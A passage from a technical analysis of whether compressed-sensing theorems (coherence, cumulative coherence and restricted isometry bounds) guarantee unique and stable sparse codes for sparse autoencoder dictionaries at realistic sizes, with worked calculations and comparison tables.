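At k = 16, the error bound for the sparsest code is 0.8/√(1 − 31/64) = 1.11 with the best possible dictionary. That is more than the length of the code, but the cosine between two such codes must still be at least 0.26. For basis pursuit at the same k, the 2006 theorem gives a bound of 6.4, which rules out no code. The bound for the sparsest code also reaches 6.4 at k = 32, because the constant grows steeply as k nears its limit (own arithmetic).

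The guarantee is weaker still for the version of basis pursuit closest to SAE training. Many SAEs learn by minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, with no fixed tolerance for the error. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantee of Regularized ℓ1-Norm Minimization and Beyond* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends the condition μ < 1/(2k − 1) to this kind of objective, for a fixed D and an exact solution for z. For the best conceivable dictionary at k = 16 and a noise of 0.4, the theorem bounds the error by about 36 if the penalty weight equals the noise level, and by about 14 with the best choice of weight (own arithmetic). Wang and colleagues note that some of their constants could be improved, but the bound would have to shrink by a factor of more than ten to be useful here.

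### Cosines in trained decoders

The decisive measurement is therefore the maximum cosine between decoder atoms in a trained SAE. We found no published value for it, so the pair at 0.9 in the table is an assumption.

The nearest available evidence comes from *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026), which reports high "self-coherence" in SAEs, defined as the mean squared cosine over all pairs of atoms. This mean cannot replace the maximum in these theorems, because two dictionaries with the same mean could have very different values of μ. In the running example, the mean squared cosine is at least 0.00024, by the third step of the Welch derivation, and moving one pair to a cosine of 0.9 would change the mean by less than one part in a hundred million (own arithmetic).

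Close pairs of atoms are plausible. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists the splitting of one feature into several atoms among the known failures of SAEs, and those atoms may well point in similar directions. Nearly opposite directions are also plausible. The same survey describes small toy networks, trained by Elhage and colleagues, that stored some features in opposite pairs, though these were the networks' own feature directions, not SAE atoms.

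The two kinds of close pair are not equally harmful to SAEs. Coherence uses absolute cosines because the theorems allow coefficients of either sign, but SAE coefficients are non-negative in practice. In the earlier plane dictionary with atoms at 0°, 60° and 120°, rotating the middle atom to 240° leaves the coherence at 1/2, so the theorem still covers only k = 1. But the three atoms now divide the plane into three sectors, and every vector has exactly one non-negative code with at most two active atoms. Before the rotation, non-negative codes with two active atoms were ambiguous (own arithmetic).

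When two atoms are nearly opposite, non-negative codes become ambiguous mainly if both atoms are active, since equal increases in their coefficients almost cancel. Activating both has little benefit for an encoder, so a large negative cosine may be fairly harmless, even though it violates the theorem's hypothesis.

If two atoms are near-duplicates with a cosine of 0.9, either one alone reproduces the unit vector halfway between them with an error of 0.22. At a tolerance of 0.4, either atom alone reproduces the halfway vector closely enough for any pair with a cosine of 0.68 or more (own arithmetic). The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique explanation for such an activation because there isn't one. But it also gives no guarantee for activations that involve neither atom, even though the pair has no bearing on whether their explanations are unique.

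### Adding up the actual cosines

μ may be too crude, because an atom with one close neighbour may be nearly orthogonal to everything else. Cumulative coherence, μ₁(s), accounts for this by summing each atom's s largest absolute cosines with other atoms and taking the largest sum in the dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses Tropp's classical result that matching pursuit finds the right atoms of every noiseless k-sparse code if μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) < 1. Cumulative coherence also improves the Gershgorin bound, because each disc's radius is at most μ₁(2k − 1), so σ_2k² is at least 1 − μ₁(2k − 1).

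This is never worse than using μ, because μ₁(s) is at most sμ. For the random dictionary, it raises the largest k covered from 4 or 5 to 6 or 7. It helps little for a learned dictionary in which two atoms have a cosine of 0.9. To cover k = 2, the next two largest cosines of each of those atoms would have to sum to less than 0.1, but among a million otherwise random directions they are about 0.07 each, or 0.14 in total (own arithmetic).

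Cumulative coherence cannot give a guarantee at k = 64 either, however well the dictionary is designed. Suppose that μ₁(s) is below 1. Then each atom's s largest cosines with other atoms add up to less than 1, so their squares do too, and each remaining cosine is below 1/s. The squared cosines of one atom with all the others therefore add up to less than 1 + m/s². But the Welch derivation shows that this sum, averaged over the atoms, is at least (m − n)/n, which is 243 in the running example. Both bounds can hold only if s is at most 64. Since s = 2k − 1, k is at most 32 (own arithmetic), the same limit as for ordinary coherence.

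### Training for low coherence

Another response is to change the SAE so that its atoms point in more distinct directions. Miller and colleagues added a penalty on the squared cosines between atoms while fine-tuning an SAE with 65,536 atoms and k = 20 on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The squared cosines fell steadily as the penalty increased. They then adapted the language model around the SAE, and its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems did not differ significantly from that of the version without a penalty. Average coherence thus seems possible to reduce without much loss of accuracy, at least on this narrow task.

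But the penalty is not designed to control the maximum overlap. To save computation, each training step applied it to 1,024 random atoms, so any given pair appeared together in only about one step in 4,096 (own arithmetic). Miller and colleagues wanted to change one feature without disturbing the others, and for that the average overlap matters more than the maximum.

Mendoza-Smith's Expander SAEs, introduced in July 2026, build the separation into the architecture. Each atom has only a few non-zero entries, at positions chosen at random before training and then fixed. This is meant to spread any small set of atoms across many different positions, with little overlap. The SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, with 512 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, had 7, 50 or 200 non-zero entries per atom. With 7, the SAE stores 73 times fewer learned decoder values than an ordinary SAE.

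This design has its own uniqueness theorem. Suppose each atom has r non-zero entries, and any set of up to 2k atoms occupies at least a fraction 1 − η of the positions it would occupy without collisions. Then every noiseless k-sparse code is unique if 2β²η < 1, where β ≥ 1 measures how unevenly an atom's weight is distributed over its r entries. A stricter condition, β²η(2k + 1) < 1 for sets of up to k + 1 atoms, bounds the cumulative coherence tightly enough for matching pursuit to succeed.

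Mendoza-Smith tested both conditions on the trained SAEs, with k between 16 and 128, by searching for sets of atoms with many collisions. Both conditions failed by a wide margin at every setting, so the certificates cover none of the values of k used in training. The paper presents the theorems as motivation for the design, not as guarantees for the trained SAEs.

The theorem fails for the denser versions because there are too few positions. Since β is at least 1, η must be below 1/2, so 2k atoms occupy more than kr positions. Only 512 positions exist, so the theorem can cover at most k = 10 when r = 50 and k = 2 when r = 200, regardless of training. Ordinary coherence would not help either, because even the best conceivable dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions is covered only up to k = 12 (own arithmetic).

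Sparse atoms also make the reconstruction worse, which directly weakens any stability bound. At k = 64, the relative error was 0.34 for an ordinary SAE, 0.42 with 200 nonzero entries per atom, and 0.54 with 7. At an error of 0.54, the two-code inequality gives a bound of 1.08 even if σ_2k equals 1, which is larger than the code length of 0.84 (own arithmetic).

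## What do restricted isometry bounds guarantee at these sizes?

In the running example, coherence theorems apply only up to k = 32. The restricted isometry constant δ_s depends on the singular values of sets of s atoms, so, unlike coherence, it can reflect that cosines are mostly small or that they cancel. Candes and colleagues stressed that coherence conditions allow about √n active atoms, whereas a random Gaussian matrix satisfies their isometry condition for k up to a constant times n/log(m/n). In the running example, n/ln(m/n) is 745 (own arithmetic), more than ten times the 64 atoms needed. The theorems therefore cover k = 64 only if that unstated constant is large enough, and their bounds are informative only if the stability constant is small enough.

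### The price of basis pursuit

Most isometry theorems concern basis pursuit. Let z be a k-sparse code that reproduces x to within ε, let ẑ be the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients that does the same, and let h = ẑ − z. The proof by Candes and colleagues starts in the same way as the two-code inequality and then has to deal with the fact that ẑ may have far more than k active atoms:

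1. Both codes reproduce x to within ε, so |Dh| ≤ 2ε.
2. The absolute coefficients of ẑ add up to no more than those of z. It follows that the absolute entries of h outside the active atoms of z add up to no more than those on them.
3. Sort the outside entries by size and cut them into blocks of 3k. The active atoms of z and the first block make up a set of 4k atoms, on which D shrinks lengths by a factor of √(1 − δ_4k) at worst. The lengths of all later blocks add up to at most 1/√3 of the length of h on the active atoms, and D stretches each block by at most √(1 + δ_3k).
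4. Subtracting the second effect from the first gives a lower limit on |Dh|, and the part of h outside the 4k atoms adds at most a factor of √(4/3) to its length.

The result is

|h| ≤ 2√(4/3) ε / (√(1 − δ_4k) − √((1 + δ_3k)/3)).

The denominator is positive when δ_3k + 3δ_4k < 2. The constant is about 8.82 when δ_4k = 1/5 and 10.47 when δ_4k = 1/4. With a perfect isometry it would still be 5.46, compared with 2 in the two-code inequality (own arithmetic), because this bound allows ẑ to be dense.

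Later work lowered the price. Candès (2008), in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing*, working alone, improved the earlier estimates. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives his condition as δ_2k < √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and his noise constant as

4√(1 + δ_2k) / (1 − (1 + √2)δ_2k).

*New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (Cai, Wang and Xu, 2009) gives a guarantee that depends only on sets of k atoms. If δ_k < 0.307, the error is at most ε/(0.307 − δ_k). The paper also gives a counterexample with δ_k just below 1/2, which shows that the threshold in a condition of this kind cannot be raised beyond 1/2. The regular simplex that limits the coherence theorems has exactly the same δ_k as this counterexample (own arithmetic).

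In *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals and Low-rank Matrices*, Cai and Zhang (2013) proved that basis pursuit is stable whenever δ_2k, the restricted isometry constant for sets of 2k atoms, is below 1/√2, or about 0.707. This limit is exact, at least when k is large, because for any higher threshold they constructed matrices that satisfy the weaker condition but on which basis pursuit fails for some sparse code. Their noise constant is 2√(2(1 + δ_2k)) / (1 − √2 δ_2k).

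### How small the error has to be

With |x| = 1 and the simplifications used before, the code has length √(1 − ε²), so a bound of Cε beats the zero guess only if

ε² < 1/(1 + C²).

Candès's constant at δ_2k = 0.2 is 8.5, so the bound is vacuous unless the unexplained fraction is below 1.4%. Without the assumption that active atoms are orthogonal, this limit lies between 1.1% and 1.7%, depending on the code. The running example leaves 16% unexplained, more than ten times the 1.4% limit. The table gives the same calculation for each theorem (own arithmetic, except for the 8.82).

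| Theorem | Hypothesis | Constant at δ = 0 | Constant at δ = 0.2 | Unexplained fraction must be below (at δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candes and colleagues | δ_3k + 3δ_4k < 2 | 5.46 | 8.82 | 1.3% |
| Candès | δ_2k < 0.414 | 4 | 8.47 | 1.4% |
| Cai, Wang and Xu | δ_k < 0.307 | 3.26 | 9.35 | 1.1% |
| Cai and Zhang | δ_2k < 0.707 | 2.83 | 4.32 | 5.1% |
| Two-code inequality | δ_2k < 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 16.7% |

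The rows assume a value of 0.2 for sets of different sizes. Because δ_s never decreases as s grows, δ_4k = 0.2 is a stricter condition on a dictionary than δ_k = 0.2.

At ε = 0.4, Candès's bound is 3.4 and Cai and Zhang's is 1.7. The code has length 0.92, which is also the error from guessing zero, and two non-negative codes of that length can differ by at most 1.30. Even with a perfect isometry, Cai and Zhang's bound would be 1.13. So at this ε, no basis pursuit theorem in the table guarantees a smaller error than guessing zero, whatever the dictionary. Only the two-code inequality does, with a slightly smaller bound of 0.89 (own arithmetic).

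The guarantees for greedy algorithms are no better. Needell and Tropp (2008) analysed CoSaMP, a relative of matching pursuit that repeatedly selects a batch of promising atoms, fits their coefficients by least squares and keeps only the k largest. If δ_4k ≤ 0.1, its error on a k-sparse code falls to at most 20 times the noise. This bound is useful only when less than 0.25% of the variance is unexplained (own arithmetic).

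The assumption that δ = 0.2 is not especially harsh either, because a dictionary of this shape cannot do much better at k = 64. Take the Gram matrix of any s atoms. Its eigenvalues differ from 1 by amounts whose mean square is the sum of the squared cosines between different atoms, divided by s. Averaged over all sets of s atoms, that equals s − 1 times the mean squared cosine in the whole dictionary, which the Welch derivation puts at 0.00024 or more. Some set must reach the average, so

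δ_s ≥ √((s − 1)(m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

For the running example, this gives δ_128 ≥ 0.176 and δ_256 ≥ 0.249. So for every dictionary of a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, Candes and colleagues' constant is at least 10, and Needell and Tropp's hypothesis fails for every k above 10 (own arithmetic).

Cai and Zhang's bound is a constant times the sum of two errors, the noise in x and the tolerance given to basis pursuit. If a true code reproduces x exactly, the noise is zero. With the tolerance still at 0.4 and δ_2k = 0.2, the bound halves to 0.86. This is slightly less than the length of the true code, so the bound excludes some codes, but few.

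Approximate sparsity, however, weakens the guarantee. The theorems by Candès and colleagues and by Candès alone also cover true codes with more than k active atoms, but they add a term to the error bound. In Candès's version, this term is a second constant, 4.2 at δ_2k = 0.2, times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients beyond the k largest, divided by √k. Suppose that k = 64 and a true code has 64 strong features and 1,000 weak ones with coefficients of 0.005. The weak ones carry only about 2.5% of the squared length of x, but their coefficients add up to 5, which makes the extra term 2.6 (own arithmetic). A long tail of weak features would therefore make the guarantee vacuous even without noise.

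### Counting every set of atoms

A separate matter is whether a dictionary with a million atoms can satisfy these hypotheses at all. Checking one directly is hopeless, so the usual method is to draw the matrix at random and prove that it probably qualifies. Let the entries of D be independent Gaussians with variance 1/n, which makes every atom's length about 1 (for a million atoms, all within about 6%). The standard argument runs as follows:

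1. For one fixed set of 2k atoms, the singular values typically lie within √(2k/n) of 1.
2. The chance that the largest of them exceeds this range by t is at most exp(−nt²/2), and the same holds for the smallest falling short of it by t.
3. There are C(m, 2k) sets of 2k atoms. The chance that at least one of them is bad is at most the number of sets times the chance for a single set. This step is the union bound.
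4. The product becomes small once t is slightly larger than √(2 ln C(m, 2k)/n).

With high probability, then, the singular values of all sets of 2k atoms lie within about

a = √(2k/n) + √(2 ln C(m, 2k)/n)

of 1, and δ_2k is at most 2a + a². Cai and Zhang's condition requires a < 0.307. For k = 5 the two terms are 0.049 and 0.245, so a = 0.295 and the condition holds. For k = 6, a is 0.321 and the argument no longer proves it. Candès's stricter condition holds only for k = 1 (own arithmetic). In both cases most of a comes from the second term, the cost of covering every set of atoms, including the enormous majority that never occur together.

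Part of the loss comes from how D is scaled. The isometry condition allows squared lengths to grow or shrink by the same amount, but (1 + a)² is further from 1 than (1 − a)² is. *Deterministic Bounds for Restricted Isometry of Compressed Sensing Matrices* (Sarvotham and Baraniuk, 2011) derives the best rescaling. If D multiplies squared lengths by factors between A and B, multiplying D by a suitable constant makes the largest deviations above and below 1 equal, and δ becomes (B − A)/(B + A). The codes don't change if x is multiplied by the same constant. After rescaling, the condition becomes a < 0.414, and the union bound proves it up to k = 10. Proving it for k = 64 this way would require about 22,000 dimensions for a million atoms (own arithmetic).

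By my calculation, a random dictionary with the same shape as the Pythia-160M SAE (4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions) satisfies the restricted isometry condition only for k = 1 active atom, or k = 2 after rescaling, whereas that SAE uses 40 active atoms.

### Sharper counts for the same matrices

The limits of 5 and 10 depend on the proof as well as the matrix. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, examined how much of the isometry method's weakness could be removed for Gaussian matrices. They kept the union bound, which they call characteristic of proofs in the field, but replaced the general tail estimate in step 2 with bounds based on the exact probability densities of the largest and smallest eigenvalues. They also measured stretching and shrinking separately. Their formulas describe the limit in which n, m and k grow in proportion, but the omitted terms are small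 at n = 4,096.

Applied to the running example, the formulas roughly double the range of k (own arithmetic):

| Requirement on a random dictionary, n = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000 | Largest k, standard tail estimate | Largest k, exact densities |
|---|---|---|
| δ_2k < 0.707 | 5 | 11 |
| δ_2k < 0.707 after rescaling | 10 | 27 |
| Two-code bound below √2 \|z\| at ε = 0.4 | 8 | about 25 |

Cai and Zhang also allow a condition on sets of 3k atoms, with a threshold of 0.816, but this raises the limits after rescaling only to about 11 and 31. Coherence covers such a dictionary up to k = 4 or 5, and cumulative coherence up to 6 or 7. The isometry theorems therefore cover a larger k than coherence does, by a factor of about six at most, but they still do not reach 64.

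Cai and Zhang's constant grows without limit as δ_2k approaches 0.707, so a dictionary can satisfy their hypothesis and still get a bound too large to be useful. At ε = 0.4, the bound is below √2 |z| only if δ_2k is below 0.069. A random dictionary exceeds that even at k = 1, where δ₂ equals the largest cosine between two of its vectors, about 0.11. Basis pursuit theorems therefore give a random dictionary no informative bound at this error for any k (own arithmetic).

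The sharper count improves the two-code inequality much more. At k = 64, the standard estimate only shows that σ_128 is above about 0.03, which gives a bound of 24 |z|. The exact densities show that σ_128 is at least 0.45, which lowers the bound to 1.8 |z|. This still exceeds √2 |z| by a modest factor, so the worst-case guarantee for a random dictionary allows two codes to disagree about every active feature. The bound would become informative if the unexplained fraction were below 9% instead of 16% (own arithmetic).

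For a random dictionary at k = 64, the isometry hypothesis is unproven. It is probably false without rescaling, and whether it holds with rescaling is unsettled. To test how much a better proof could tighten their bounds, Blanchard and colleagues searched random matrices with 200 and 400 rows for especially bad sets of atoms. Their bound on stretching was never more than 1.83 times the worst value found, and their bound on shrinking never more than 1.32 times. If those factors also held in the running example, δ_128 would be at least 1.0 before rescaling, which violates the hypothesis, and at least 0.67 after rescaling, which is just within the allowed range (own arithmetic). However, the searches used at most about twenty atoms per dimension, and the running example has 244.

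Better dictionaries than random ones may exist. For pairs of atoms, Sarvotham and Baraniuk found that the best known arrangements are much better than Gaussian matrices. But Needell and Tropp knew of no explicit matrix with isometry constants comparable to those of random ones, and thought it might never be possible to identify one because the condition is so hard to check.

### What "of order n/log(m/n)" leaves out

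Blanchard and colleagues also compared the isometry method with two other ways of proving that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code of a Gaussian matrix from noiseless data. They plotted the number of dimensions each method requires per active atom against the ratio of n to m. At the most favourable ratio, an isometry theorem by Foucart and Lai, then the strongest available, requires n ≥ 317k. A geometric argument by Rudelson and Vershynin requires n ≥ 56k, and Donoho's analysis of high-dimensional polytopes requires n ≥ 5.9k.

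With 4,096 dimensions, these figures correspond to at most 12, 73 and 694 active atoms. With a million atoms, the ratio of dimensions to atoms is far from the most favourable, and the published formulas give 7 active atoms for the isometry theorem and 38 for the geometric argument (own arithmetic). The matrices and the algorithm are the same in every case, so the differences come entirely from the proofs. An isometry theorem's failure to cover k = 64 is therefore weak evidence about whether basis pursuit would succeed.

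Isometry remained popular because it applies to many algorithms and kinds of matrix, and because it guarantees stability to noise as well as exact recovery. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the limits for noiseless recovery are also upper limits for stable recovery, since the stability constants in the isometry theorem grow without bound as k approaches its limit. They mention work by Hassibi and Xu that uses polytopes to prove stability over a substantially larger range than isometry does.

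A statement that k may be of order n/log(m/n) is compatible with all of these numbers. Needell and Tropp, for instance, give the requirement for a Gaussian matrix as n ≥ C s log(m/s)/δ², where s is the number of atoms in a set, and describe C as a universal constant that may change from one appearance to the next. The union bound shows what goes into it. For small k, ln C(m, 2k) is about 2k ln(em/2k), so the second term of a stays below t only if

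k ≤ (t²/4) · n / ln(em/2k).

At k = 5, the first term uses 0.049 of the permitted 0.307, leaving t = 0.257, so the factor t²/4 is about 1/60. The logarithm is also 12.5 rather than ln(m/n) = 5.5, because sets of ten atoms are much smaller than n. Dividing 745 by 60 and then by 2.3 gives 5.4, consistent with the limit of 5 (own arithmetic). The formula with logarithms correctly describes how k grows with n, but determining whether k = 64 is covered requires the factor of 1/60. Covering 64 would require a constant of about 1/12.

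### One close pair is enough

Everything so far concerns random or ideal dictionaries. For a learned one, two atoms can decide the matter. Let a and b be atoms with a cosine of c > 0. The code with coefficients 1/√2 and −1/√2 has length 1, and its image has squared length

|a − b|²/2 = 1 − c.

With two positive coefficients, the squared length is 1 + c. So δ₂ and every δ_2k are at least c, and σ_2k is at most √(1 − c). If the cosine is negative, the two squared lengths swap, and the same bounds hold with |c| in place of c. Rescaling does not help, because 1 + c and 1 − c are already equally far from 1. Sarvotham and Baraniuk describe the two-atom case as a problem of keeping every pair of directions as far apart as possible.

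If two dictionary vectors are less than 45° apart, their cosine is above 0.707 and the dictionary violates Cai and Zhang's condition. Since that condition is sharp, no theorem that requires only a limit on δ_2k can cover such a dictionary. The table shows the consequences in the running example (own arithmetic).

| Cosine of the closest pair | δ_2k is at least | σ_2k is at most | Two-code bound is at least | Basis pursuit conditions on δ_2k that fail |
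|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.05 | Candès |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 1.49 | Candès; Cai and Zhang |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 2.5 | Candès; Cai and Zhang |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 8.0 | Candès; Cai and Zhang |

This argument does not depend on the dimension, the dictionary size or the sparsity. A dictionary with one near-duplicate pair fails at both k = 1 and k = 64, whatever the dimension. As with coherence, the outcome for a trained SAE depends on its largest cosine, which nobody seems to have published.

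Removing one atom from each close pair would remove this obstacle but would not establish the hypothesis. One would still have to certify the remaining dictionary, in practice from its coherence. Gershgorin's theorem gives δ_2k ≤ (2k − 1)μ, so certifying Cai and Zhang's condition at k = 64 would require a coherence below 0.0056, about a third of the Welch bound, which is the lower limit on coherence. Even a dictionary that attained the Welch bound could be certified this way only up to k = 23 (own arithmetic), whereas the coherence theorem itself covers k up to 32.

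A large group of atoms can violate the restricted isometry condition even if no two of them are close. Suppose 128 atoms all have a cosine of 0.04 with one another, as they would if each had 4% of its squared length along a shared direction. Their Gram matrix then has one eigenvalue of 1 + 127 × 0.04 = 6.08, and the other 127 are 0.96. The ratio between these values is 6.3, but Cai and Zhang's condition allows at most 5.8, even after rescaling (own arithmetic). The features of a language model could plausibly share a direction to this extent.

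But this failure differs from that of a near-duplicate pair. The shared direction makes D stretch some codes but hardly shrink any, so σ for this set is 0.98 and the two-code inequality is almost unaffected. Blanchard and colleagues note that δ_2k < 1 is often mistaken for a necessary condition for uniqueness, though uniqueness depends only on the lower side. A learned dictionary can therefore violate every isometry hypothesis by a wide margin and still determine its sparse codes well, provided σ_2k is not close to zero.

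## How fast do the constants grow near the uniqueness limit, and is the growth real?

In 4,096 dimensions almost every dictionary has a spark of 4,097, so k-sparse codes are unique up to k = 2,048. The guarantees in the last two sections stop at much smaller k. The coherence guarantee reaches only k = 32 even for the best possible dictionary, and for a random dictionary at an error of 0.4, the two-code bound is informative only up to about k = 25. As k approaches these limits, part of the growth in the constants is noise amplification that no method can avoid, and part comes from the proofs.

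### Every unique code is stable, by some factor

Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten's theorem also covers codes between the coherence limit and the uniqueness limit. Their example has 1,000 atoms in 500 dimensions, made from two orthonormal bases. The coherence theorem covers codes only up to k = 11 there, but codes are unique up to k = 250 if the spark is as large as possible.

Every unique code is stable because, when the spark exceeds 2k, any 2k atoms are linearly independent and their smallest singular value is positive. There are finitely many sets of 2k atoms, so the smallest of these values, σ_2k, is also positive. But this argument doesn't show how large σ_2k is. Two atoms 0.01° apart are linearly independent, and they alone push 1/σ_2k above 8,000 (own arithmetic). Adding an atom to a set cannot raise its smallest singular value, so 1/σ_2k never falls as k grows. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten conclude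 that sparser solutions are "more stable".

The factor 1/σ_2k is a property of the dictionary, and for every dictionary some activation attains the two-code inequality exactly:

1. Take the 2k atoms with the smallest singular value σ_2k, and let h be the code of length 1 on them that D shrinks the most, so that |Dh| = σ_2k.
2. Let z equal h on the first k of these atoms and zero elsewhere. Let z′ equal −h on the other k atoms. Then z − z′ = h.
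3. Let x be the midpoint of Dz and Dz′. Each code then reproduces x with an error of σ_2k/2.
4. The inequality allows the codes to differ by 2 × (σ_2k/2)/σ_2k = 1, which is exactly the length of h.

Any rule that computes a code from x has to give one answer here, and that answer is at least 1/2 away from z or from z′. The noise was σ_2k/2, so no rule can guarantee an error below 1/σ_2k times the noise. *Fundamental performance limits for ideal decoders in high-dimensional linear inverse problems* (Bourrier, Davies and colleagues, 2013) proves that, for exactly k-sparse codes and with no limit on computation, some decoder has an error of at most 2/σ_2k times the noise, plus an arbitrarily small term. The best possible constant therefore lies between 1/σ_2k and 2/σ_2k. A published constant that grows much faster than 1/σ_2k reflects a particular algorithm or a loose estimate.

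### The coherence constant

For a coherence of 1/64, the theorem for the sparsest code multiplies the squared error by 1/(1 − (2k − 1)/64). The table compares this factor with the tightest available upper bound on 1/σ_2k² for a random dictionary of the same shape, which I calculated from the eigenvalue densities that Blanchard and colleagues used.

| k | Squared-error factor at μ = 1/64 | Resulting bound at ε = 0.4 | Ceiling on 1/σ_2k², random dictionary |
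|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 24 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 12.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 32 | 64 | 6.4 | 3.0 |

The random dictionary has a coherence of about 0.11, seven times higher, yet its constants don't rise steeply at k = 32. So dictionaries of this size don't generally show the steep rise in the second column.

The factor of 64 is still attainable exactly. When 65 unit vectors point to the corners of a regular simplex, every pair has a cosine of −1/64. The sum of any 64 of them has a squared length of 64 − 64 × 63/64 = 1, while the code for that sum, with 64 coefficients of 1, has a squared length of 64.

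Reversing the direction of the last 32 atoms turns this into two explanations of one activation without changing any absolute cosine. Let z have coefficients of 1 on the first 32 atoms and z′ coefficients of 1 on the other 32. Both codes are non-negative and share no active feature, so they are as far apart as two such codes can be. Their reconstructions each have length 4.06 and are 1 apart. Either code reproduces the midpoint of the two reconstructions with a relative error of 0.124, which leaves 1.5% of the squared length unexplained (own arithmetic).

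The coherence constant thus describes the worst dictionary with a given μ. It is unclear whether a million-atom dictionary could contain such a simplex and have a coherence of only 1/64.

### The isometry constant

Candès's 2008 constant for basis pursuit grows even more steeply. The table lists it with two other constants for the same matrix (own calculations from the published formulas).

| δ_2k | Candès, 2008 | Cai and Zhang, 2013 | Two-code inequality |
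|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 138 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | none | 12 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | none | 24 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | none | 367 | 3.7 |

At δ_2k = 0.4, the first constant is eighteen times the second for the same matrix and algorithm, so the first constant's divergence at √2 − 1 comes from the proof.

We can trace the number √2 − 1 using a remark in Cai and colleagues' 2008 paper on ℓ1 minimisation. They use a second quantity, θ, the largest inner product between the images of two unit-length codes that share no atoms, one k-sparse and the other 2k-sparse. Basis pursuit works if δ_2k + θ < 1. We can bound θ by splitting the 2k-sparse code into two k-sparse halves. Each half contributes at most δ_2k times its length, and together they contribute at most √2 δ_2k. The condition therefore holds if (1 + √2)δ_2k < 1, which is the same as δ_2k < √2 − 1. A matrix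 whose θ is below this bound can have a larger δ_2k and still satisfy the original condition. Cai and colleagues also weakened that condition so that it involves sets of only 1.5k atoms.

The threshold on δ_2k then rose from 0.472 to 0.497, 0.5 and 4/√41 (about 0.625), according to Cai and Zhang, who raised it to 0.707. Earlier proofs sorted the small entries of the basis pursuit error into blocks and added up the worst case for each block. Cai and Zhang instead showed that a vector with limits on the size of each entry and on the total size of all entries is a weighted average of sparse vectors with the same limits. The isometry condition applies directly to each of those sparse vectors, which gives a tighter bound.

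The divergence at 0.707 is different because basis pursuit actually fails on Cai and Zhang's counterexamples. Its error on them does not shrink to zero as the noise does. The construction requires k to be at least 5 divided by the margin above 0.707. At k = 64 the smallest such margin is 0.078, so the construction guarantees failures only when δ_2k is allowed to reach 0.785 (own arithmetic). The counterexamples show where the constant must diverge, at least for large k, but not how fast it must grow as δ_2k approaches that limit.

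This failure is specific to basis pursuit. At δ_2k = 0.785, two 64-sparse codes that each reproduce x to within ε still differ by at most 4.3ε (own arithmetic). Basis pursuit fails because it picks the code with the smallest sum of coefficients, which need not be 64-sparse. An SAE with a TopK encoder always returns a sparse code, so neither isometry curve describes how its codes respond to noise.

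### The random dictionary

For a random dictionary we can bracket 1/σ_2k itself. The union bound gives a ceiling that holds with high probability, either with the standard tail estimate or with the exact densities. A floor comes from building a bad set of atoms:

1. Divide the million atoms into 2k equal groups.
2. Take one atom from each group in turn, with a coefficient of 1 or −1, and choose it to cancel as much of the running sum as possible.
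3. Compare the length of the final sum with √(2k), the length of the code.

For k = 64, each group has about 7,800 atoms, and the best of them typically has a cosine of 0.062 with the running sum. After 128 steps the sum has a length of about 6.8 and the code has a length of 11.3, so σ_128 is at most 0.60. The last column of the table gives the unexplained fraction below which the two-code bound, using the sharper ceiling, would be less than √2 |z|. I calculated all of these figures myself.

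| k | Ceiling on 1/σ_2k, standard estimate | Ceiling, exact densities | Floor, constructed set | Unexplained fraction must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.35 | 1.2 | 22% |
| 32 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 64 | 28 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 9% |
| 200 | none | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.8% |
| 370 | none | 15 | 3.0 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | none | 4,400 | 4.6 | 0.000003% |

With the standard tail estimate, the ceiling rises sharply at k = 64 and disappears at k = 70. The exact densities show nothing unusual there, so the divergence is an artefact of the estimate. The true amplification at k = 64 is between 1.7 and 2.2.

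The union bound left open whether the two-code bound is informative at k = 64 and ε = 0.4. That requires σ_128 to exceed 0.617, and the constructed set shows that it does not, so even an exact calculation of σ_128 would leave the bound above √2 |z|. Two 64-sparse codes may still be unable to disagree completely at an error of 0.4. When we split the constructed set into two codes of 64 atoms each, no activation has a relative error below about 0.5 for both reconstructions (own arithmetic). Other sets may allow a smaller error, but the greedy construction does not find them.

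Between k = 200 and k = 1,000 the floor and the ceiling move far apart, and we cannot tell how much of the certified growth is real. Near the uniqueness limit the growth is certainly real. Any 4,095 atoms of the random dictionary span every direction but one. Each of the remaining 996,000 or so atoms has a component in that last direction, typically about 1/64, but the smallest is only about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The atom with the smallest component is within that distance of a combination of the other 4,095, so 1/σ_2k at k = 2,048 is at least about fifty million. Two codes could then disagree completely at a relative error of around 10⁻⁸, which is smaller than the error from rounding the activation to 32-bit numbers. The union bound doesn't help here because its ceiling has more than 11,500 digits (own arithmetic).

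A formula from Bah and Tanner (2012), in *Bounds of restricted isometry constants in extreme asymptotics*, shows how the ceiling depends on the size of the dictionary. They worked out explicit approximations to the bounds of Blanchard and colleagues for Gaussian matrices with far more columns than rows. With r = 2k/n, their lower bound on σ_2k² is roughly

exp(−(3r + 1)/(1 − r)) · (r³n²/m²)^(r/(1 − r)).

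The exponent r/(1 − r) is small when k is small and grows without limit as 2k approaches n. Doubling the number of atoms raises the ceiling on 1/σ_2k by about 2% at k = 64, nearly doubles it at k = 1,000, and multiplies it by almost seven at k = 1,500 (own arithmetic). At the sparsities developers use, a larger dictionary of random atoms would therefore reduce stability only slightly.

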